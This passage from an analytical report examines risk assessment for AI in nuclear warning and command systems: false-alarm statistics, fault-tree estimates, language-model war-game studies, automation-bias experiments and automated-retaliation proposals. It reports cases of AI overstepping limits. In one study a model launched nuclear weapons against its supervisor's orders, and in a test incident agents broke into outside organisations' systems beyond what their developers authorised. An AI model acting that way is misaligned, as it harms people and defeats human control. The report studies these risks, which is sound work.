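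The state can reject a poor model after relatively few trials, but no feasible amount of testing will show that a good one meets the ceiling. For example, if the fusion model raised two false alarms in its first 300 trials, that would be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000.

### What an alarm is worth

Even if the state knew the fusion model's error rates exactly, it would not know how much to trust an alarm. Suppose a detector reports 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Officers who see an alarm need to know how likely it is that an attack is under way, and that also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

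If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a million days will contain about one attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of the alarms will be real. If the daily chance is one in a thousand, as it might be in a severe crisis, a million days will contain 1,000 attacks. The detector will report 990 of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms will be real. These calculations apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating the probability of a cause given new evidence.

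The detector works equally well in both cases. In a crisis lasting 30 days, it would have a 0.3 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and a leader who did the calculation correctly after an alarm would put the chance of an attack at 91 percent. The calculation protects the leader only if the figure of one in a thousand is right. Nobody can measure that figure, and Soviet intelligence in 1983 shows how wrong a government can be about it.

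According to the analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD's procedures once included a rough version of this reasoning. They gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. During high tension, then, one false alarm from one kind of sensor could have been sufficient.

A second sensor can provide much stronger evidence of an attack if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm on a day when the prior chance of attack was one in a million. If the two detectors make errors independently, the probability of an attack rises from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. If both alarms come from the same fault, it stays at about 1 percent. An officer who saw a satellite alarm and a radar alarm, and didn't know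 that the fusion model had produced both, could think an attack was 99 percent likely when the probability was about 1 percent.

The model's confidence score has a related problem. The records contain no real attacks, so developers might train the model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms. The model would then calculate probabilities as if half of all cases were attacks. With the error rates above, it would report a 99.99 percent probability of attack on an ordinary day when the correct figure was about 1 percent. Developers can correct for this by choosing a prior probability of attack, so the state should ask them which figure they assumed and whether it changes in a crisis.

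### Published estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues made one of the most detailed public attempts to estimate the risk from false alarms. They define inadvertent nuclear war as a launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, and they consider only the United States and Russia. They use a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

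The model assumes that false alarms occur at random at the rates recorded in the United States between 1977 and 1983, and that the Russian system behaves like the American one. Its most likely value for the rate of U.S.-Russian crises is one every 50 years, based on the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also assumes that either side would act on less evidence during a crisis. The researchers gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations.

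The June 2013 preprint gives a median estimate of 0.9 percent a year and a mean of 2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the results run from 0.02 to 7 percent, a 350-fold range. A second version of the estimate assumes that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis. Its median is 0.3 percent, and its results range from 0.001 to 5 percent, a 5,000-fold range.

The estimated probability of nuclear war depends heavily on how likely a leader is to launch after a false warning that has reached the highest stage. Barrett and colleagues know of one such case, in 1995, when Russian systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile and the Russian leadership did not launch. To estimate such probabilities, they first treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then update on the record. With one case and no launch, this gives an average of one in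 three. Someone who knew more about how leaders behave might choose a far lower figure, which would reduce the estimated probability of war. The researchers acknowledge that their method is weakest here. They also think that some of their inputs are too high, while omitting some kinds of failure makes the total too low. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

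Another estimate, by the engineer Martin Hellman, puts the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 percent a year. This agrees with the estimate by Barrett and colleagues, but the two are not fully independent, so the agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Barrett and colleagues took their figures for the frequency of crises from Hellman. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that even an estimate correct to within a factor of ten might be useful, because people's guesses vary so widely.

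These estimates make the proposed ceiling hard to apply. A risk of 0.9 percent a year is 90,000 times higher than 1 in 10,000,000, and even the bottom of the second version's range is 100 times higher. If the estimates are even roughly right, a state that applied the ceiling to its whole system would have to overhaul that system whether or not it adopted AI. If it applied the ceiling only to the risk that AI added, it would have to detect a change of 1 in 10,000,000 in a quantity that the best public model cannot estimate to within a factor of 100.

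### Comparing options without knowing the total

The model is more helpful for comparing options, because some of the uncertain inputs are the same for each option and partly cancel out. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. If both kept their forces at a lower level of alert half the time, without the other side being able to tell when, it would fall to about 0.5 percent. Neither measure involves AI, but the state in the example should include such measures in its comparison.

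The same model gives a rough idea of the benefit of a faster assessment. It assumes the time to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the fraction still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average. In the fusion example, a launch order has to go out by minute 20. If false alarms take 5 minutes to resolve on average, 1.8 percent will still be unresolved by then. If the fusion model reduces the average to 4 minutes, only 0.7 percent will be. These times are illustrative. Saving that minute would prevent nearly two-thirds of the cases in which a leader has to decide without knowing whether the attack is real.

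This is a serious argument for using the model, and a state that refused to quantify anything would miss it. But the argument depends on the shape of the distribution, which Barrett and colleagues say they lacked the data to check. The alarms that last 20 minutes are likely to be the most unusual ones, and a learned model may help least with those. It could reduce the average by resolving easy cases quickly, without improving the handling of dangerous ones.

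The National Academies' 2023 report also favours comparisons. It cites little direct evidence about the overall probability of nuclear war and calls the policy relevance of such an estimate unclear. It finds more value in narrower questions, such as how often a detector gives false positives and false negatives, or how much different investments would reduce a risk.

The more often an event happens, the sooner the state could answer such a question. If the fusion model halved the number of missile display conferences from 143 a year, the state would notice within months. If the model halved the number of threat assessment conferences from 0.86 a year, the state would need more than 20 years of records for a good chance of showing that the drop was not luck. The records would never show a change in the number of mistaken launches unless such a launch had happened.

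| What the state wants to know | Evidence it can get | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| How often sensors and links break down | Maintenance records | A good estimate |
| How often the model raises minor false alarms | Recorded and live sensor data | A good estimate for ordinary conditions |
| How often it would miss an attack | Missile tests and simulated attacks | An estimate that is only as good as the simulations |
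| How often officers would pass on its errors | Drills | An upper limit for conditions like those in the drills |
| How likely the safeguards are to fail together | Design reviews, deliberately introduced faults | A list of the shared faults found so far |
| How likely an attack is on a given day | Intelligence | Judgement |
| Whether a leader would launch on a false warning | One known case | Almost nothing |

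The table leaves out AI in neighbouring systems. Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that such AI complicates any estimate of the risk.

The U.S. government seems to have little of this analysis. A second volume from the same study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found few attempts in government to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. The main exception is Strategic Command's assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail. Analysts update it daily, and the command has used it to brief the president. But it is qualitative, and its official scope excludes AI, accidental launch and inadvertent launch.

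The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends measuring how often a model makes things up under realistic conditions, how operators use it when they are tired or under pressure, and how both respond to simulated attacks on the software. These tests would supply evidence for the middle rows of the table. The proposal sets no numerical limit, so officials would still have to decide how good a result has to be.

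Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are hard to capture with probabilistic methods, and they recommend keeping several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation shows. They also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that pledges of human control are inadequate on their own.

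If the risk cannot be quantified, the state can still use the ceiling to reject any design that exceeds it even on assumptions that favour the design. The version of the fusion model with one shared display fails this test because its estimated risk is 1 in 20,000 even with only one false report a year and redundant systems that catch 999 errors in 1,000. The version with separate safeguards passes only if the safeguards are independent and no branch is missing from the tree.

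## What experiments with AI models and human operators show

A state cannot learn from records how an AI model behaves in a nuclear crisis or how often officers accept its mistakes, but researchers have run experiments on both questions. In most of the experiments on models, a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, acts for a country or advises it. The main experiments on people test whether someone changes an answer after hearing from an AI.

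### The war games of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. The models could do anything from negotiating a trade agreement to launching nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

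*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes these models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and adds that the game had no nuclear options. Both later papers say that changes to the scenario changed the models' behavior.

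Later studies used newer models, longer games and many more questions. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not prevent it, and in some simulations a model launched nuclear weapons against its supervisor's orders. But the two large studies of 2026 had no human participants, so the evidence here that models are more aggressive than people still comes from a game without nuclear weapons, played by models that are more than two years old.

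### Payne's simulated crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, which loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. The opponent saw the resulting action but did not know that the escalation was accidental.

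The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

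In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but both times because an accident in the game escalated a less severe action it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight available actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

Nuclear threats usually did not make the other side back down. Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of them.

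GPT-5.2 behaved differently when the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its open-ended games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In one of these games, it mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a large conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. The models' forecasts were fairly accurate on average but tended to fail at moments like this, which is another reason not to judge prediction software by its average accuracy.

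Payne concludes that developers should test models under different time pressures. He acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. He also says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

A more basic problem is that the rules rewarded escalation, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing the game well. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. The models saw the results of earlier turns, so they could learn that they lost territory by holding back. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces, but none of the conditions for victory depended on how many people died.

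The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, because all three played under the same ones and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 repeatedly accepted defeat in open-ended games when escalating might have saved it. Payne suspects that its training to avoid harmful answers made it more restrained, though he cannot prove this from outside the company. GPT-5.2 stopped showing this restraint when it faced a deadline. A state could easily create similar conditions by telling an advisory model to protect the country's position and answer within minutes.

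### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for single recommendations instead of having them play a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences about the situation, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

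In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of responses that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended threatening nuclear force, not using it. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 percent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

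The models often contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a question. The table gives the results for the escalation prompts.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% of prompts | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
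| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An officer who asked DeepSeek the same question several times would often get both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's output. A developer could reduce that randomness, which would make the model repeat itself more often but would not make its answers better justified. Consistent answers can also be dangerous. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

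On average, models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap could be bias, but it could also reflect real differences in policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

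Wording had a smaller effect. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

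Good behaviour on one kind of question did not predict good behaviour on another. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of responses, more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate in 69 percent of the arms-control responses. Almost every response from every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

The multiple-choice format excluded some advice that models would otherwise give. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation responses. In arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The reported refusal rates may therefore make the models look less cooperative than they would be in an open conversation.

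### Why the two studies give such different pictures

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study but recommended their use in fewer than 2 percent of its responses in the benchmark.

Part of the difference arises because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games. The remaining gap probably comes from the deadlines, the opponents' escalation and the scoring.

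So there is no single rate at which GPT-5.2 resorts to nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to use a language model would have to test the complete system it planned to install, with the same instructions, data and tools, as Jensen and colleagues also recommend.

### From war games to a warning system

No state is known to plan to give a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision to launch. The war-game results therefore matter mainly for models that recommend actions or write what officials read.

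War games provide very little evidence about a model that classifies sensor readings. Such a model does not choose between threats and concessions, so nobody can measure how readily it escalates. Its important errors are false alarms and missed attacks, and war games would not show how often it makes them.

The state's fusion model is partly an exception, because it also takes in intelligence reports. Its developers might use a language model to read them, and that component could respond to wording or to the name of a country. The state can test for this by writing several versions of a report that contain the same facts but differ in phrasing, suspected attacker, or stated time remaining. If changing only the phrasing greatly changed the estimated probability of attack, the state would have good reason to keep intelligence reports out of the model.

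The lack of real stakes affects experiments on models and people differently. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that held leaders back in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A model in a real warning centre would also lack that fear, so the games may be realistic in this respect. But the prompts in a game look like a game, and a model might respond differently to the messages in a real crisis. People taking a survey know that nobody will die if they misidentify an aircraft, so they may not feel the fear they would feel in a real crisis.

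AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out many steps by themselves, can also fail in ways that war games and multiple-choice questions would not reveal. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an incident the month before in which OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. In July, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In both cases the agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, so good results in earlier tests did not guarantee that they would stay within their limits. A sensor classifier could not do anything similar because it has no tools. A state that used agents to gather intelligence for a warning centre would need technical limits on what they could reach, not just instructions.

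### How people respond to an AI's advice

The event tree for the fusion model depends heavily on how often officers accept a false report. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest of the experiments on people, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct, and varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

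People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more.

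The curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Someone who changed a wrong answer after good advice counts the same as someone who gave up a correct answer.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at mistakes more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

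The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate error rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and AI background.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure may overstate how often people rejected the advice, because the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting it. The number of rounds suggests that they included people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who therefore had nothing to change.

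Military training might explain why the cadets made fewer mistakes, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and knew more about AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Changing an answer for that reason is sensible only if the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

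Error rates could be higher in a warning centre than in the experiment. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the officers in the example see the fusion model's estimate alongside their other displays. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, while a good fusion model might be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the model could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

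Other differences could make the rates too high. Warning officers have far more training than someone who has just practised on five pictures, and they can call a radar site. They also know what is at stake, although the stress could improve or worsen their judgement.

Military accidents show that crews can trust automated systems too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to both, and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the system's output. Telling warning officers to distrust the fusion model would therefore not be safe,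 because they might then ignore it when it correctly indicated no attack.

### What the results change in the estimate

The state could use the cadets' results to adjust its event tree. In the version with one shared display, the officers missed half of the false reports that reached them, and the chance of a mistaken launch was 1 in 20,000 per year. If they missed 8 percent instead, the chance would fall to 1 in 125,000. At the public's rate of 18 percent, it would be about 1 in 56,000. The other numbers in the tree are still illustrative, and even 1 in 125,000 is 80 times the suggested ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000.

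The state could get a better figure by running drills with its own officers. Some crews could record their own assessment before seeing the model's, and others could see the model's from the start. If the first group caught more of the model's errors, the state would have to decide whether the improvement was worth the extra time. The drills should run for months and include only a few model errors, so that the officers get used to a model that is nearly always right.

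Drills should also include attacks that the model fails to report. An officer who sees a low estimate from the fusion model might pay less attention to a faint signal on another display. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this kind of error, because participants could change their answers only after receiving a recommendation.

The experiments are least helpful on the last step of the tree, in which leaders act on a false warning. The participants were cadets and members of the public who identified aircraft and never had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. How a model acts when playing an invented president is poor evidence of what a real president would do with six minutes left. The experiments also don't measure how a rival government would react if it learned that the fusion model was in use.

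## Allowing for what rivals will do

So far the state in the example has compared the fusion model with its own alternatives, as if other governments would change nothing. But a rival might deploy a similar model first, or build missiles that leave less time to assess a warning. Either could make the present system more dangerous, so a state that doesn't use AI is also taking a risk.

### The case for deploying

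In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States would have less and less warning of a nuclear attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the country, and missiles later cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles, which can avoid radar by flying low and taking indirect routes. If such weapons could destroy the command centres before the president gave an order, an adversary might come to think that a surprise attack would work.

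In the fusion example, where all times are illustrative, the missiles arrive after 25 minutes and everything except the leader's decision takes 19, which leaves 6 minutes to decide, or 9 with the fusion model. If a rival deployed missiles that arrived in 20 minutes, the leader would have 1 minute without the model and 4 with it, which is a much stronger reason to adopt it. But if the missiles arrived in 15 minutes, the leader would have no time either way, because the other steps take 16 minutes even with the model. The state would then have to automate the decision itself or stop relying on launch on warning.

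Refraining from using AI could also push a government towards something more dangerous. Lowther and McGiffin consider one alternative, which is to attack first when intelligence indicates that an enemy is about to strike. A government that expected to lose its command centres within minutes might find this tempting, even though no sensor would yet have detected a launch.

Lowther (2019) replies to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that people expect AI to be perfect, while humans make mistakes because of stress, bias and groupthink. He thinks competition with Russia and China may force the United States to adopt technologies that its leaders now rule out, because he believes those governments have no moral qualms about using them. He gives no evidence of what either country plans for its nuclear command, and China's leader has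 publicly supported human control over nuclear use. But the argument doesn't depend on rivals being unscrupulous, since even a cautious rival might deploy first because it feared that others would.

### A proposal for automated retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI system that could retaliate automatically. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack, and the AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. This was the last of four options, after building forces that could survive a first strike (such as missiles on trucks and trains), adopting a policy of attacking first, and placing missiles close to rivals to push them into arms control. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever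 option the government chose. In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man.

They restated the proposal more firmly in 2024, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. The new version has two modes. In manual mode, AI processes the warning data and shows the president the option closest to the one he chose in peacetime. In automatic mode, the system detects incoming weapons, matches the attack to a chosen response and authorises it. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not.

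Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI decision-making authority. The president would choose the responses, but in automatic mode the software would decide whether an attack was happening. Officers had to answer that question in every false alarm from 1960 to 1983. It is therefore hard to accept Lin's statement that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch, unless the president's choice of responses months earlier counts as the decision to launch.

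Requiring several algorithms to agree would help less than it seems. Algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could fail on the same inputs, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Lowther and McGiffin also want to keep the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm a launch. This is a better safeguard, but it would be weaker if one model interpreted the data from both sensors.

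In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes the claim that new Russian weapons have changed the situation. He writes that hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles over a long flight, so leaders would have more time, though they would know less about where the weapons would land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. He concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but notes that they have been one for decades.

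O'Brien also doubts that an automated system could cope with a real crisis, because an adversary would feed false data to the system's sensors beforehand and attack its sensors and networks once fighting began. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also raises the problem of manipulated inputs. O'Brien would instead protect the people who give the orders, with mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He suggests the United States could also copy Britain's practice of sending submarines to sea with sealed orders.

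O'Brien still thinks AI software that quickly connected related pieces of intelligence would be invaluable in a crisis. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended.

Even if Lowther and McGiffin are right that time is short, their argument supports O'Brien's measures at least as well as it supports automatic launch. If leaders and forces can survive an attack, they don't need to respond within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on survival means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. Launching on warning would not prevent these deaths either, though it might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired. They also point out that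 presidents do not take part in regular nuclear exercises. Their proposal that each new president work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime may be their most useful suggestion, and it needs no AI.

### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

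Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 account leaves out the officer. In their version, loss of contact leads to the launch of special missiles that transmit launch codes to the remaining forces. The two accounts may be compatible if the officer would have launched those missiles. But an analyst who relied only on Lowther and McGiffin's account would think the system was more automatic than it probably was.

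Perimeter may still exist. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (Reader Supported News) reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. Both men had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, because the system deters an attack only if other countries believe it works. Schwartz and Horowitz classify Perimeter as a system that follows programmed rules, so its history is not evidence about learned models.

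Perimeter is also a poor precedent for the American proposal. By Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it required both an explosion and a loss of contact, so radar echoes from the moon could not have set it off. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded. Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say it may have given Soviet leaders the confidence to ride out an attack.

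Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on U.S.-Russian nuclear arms, gives another explanation in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He thinks Russia automated because it doubted that its own people would carry out an order. The United States trusts its crews and has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, so he thinks it would take on substantial risk for very little benefit by automating.

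### Whether automated threats are more believable

A state might also automate launch decisions to make its threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, because fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

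*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint, first reported three survey experiments that tested this in Britain. In an imagined 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Russian forces have orders to carry out the threat in the usual way. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants in both versions learn that British and American intelligence has confirmed the arrangement.

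The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the ordinary one.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference: about 39% in both versions |
| Support for military action despite the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
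| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed military action after the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent after the ordinary one. The automated threat included a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision, which the researchers removed from the later experiments to make the test harder. Each member of Parliament read both versions of the threat, in random order.

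Puzzlingly, the automated threat made the politicians more willing to back down, even though it didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or thought backing down from it would be easier to justify to the public. Among 117 people, a change of nine percentage points is about ten people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

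The experiments probably overstate what a real government would gain, because participants were told that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to convince its rivals of this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that states would be very unlikely to show anyone the source code and would have a reason to bluff. They add that even the possibility that the claim was true might make rivals back down.

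They conclude that automation may tempt some governments, especially one that fears losing its leadership in a first strike or is losing a conventional war, but they do not recommend it. A country threatened by such a system would gain little by automating its own launch decisions, since this would not make the other side's threat any less believable. They advise strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike and announcing in advance sanctions against any state that builds an automated launch system.

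### The memorandum of January 2026

In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the U.S. defence secretary told senior officials and commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

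The memorandum, dated 9 January, concerns military AI in general and never mentions nuclear weapons, although it refers to a classified annex. It requires the armed forces to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of public release. Officials must remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. One of the memorandum's seven leading projects would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support.

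For much military software, this is a reasonable bet. If a program for ordering spare parts makes mistakes, its users will notice and the developers can fix it, so early use produces knowledge that further testing might not. The secretary makes this argument when he calls for projects in which "failure accelerates learning". In nuclear warning, however, the failures that matter most are too rare to learn from and could be irreversible. A 30-day schedule would also defeat the purpose of the drills that the state in the example needs. If officers spend months learning when to doubt one version of the fusion model, a new version every few weeks would make much of that knowledge obsolete.

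The memorandum gives no figures for either side of its comparison. Its general rule could still affect nuclear decisions if it covered a battle-management system that was connected to a warning centre but that nobody had classified as nuclear.

### Three games between two states

Whether the secretary's comparison is right for nuclear warning depends on what each side loses by deploying and by refraining. In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states each choose whether to deploy a warning model. All the numbers are illustrative annual losses that combine the expected harm from accidents, attacks and threats. If both states refrain, each loses 10.

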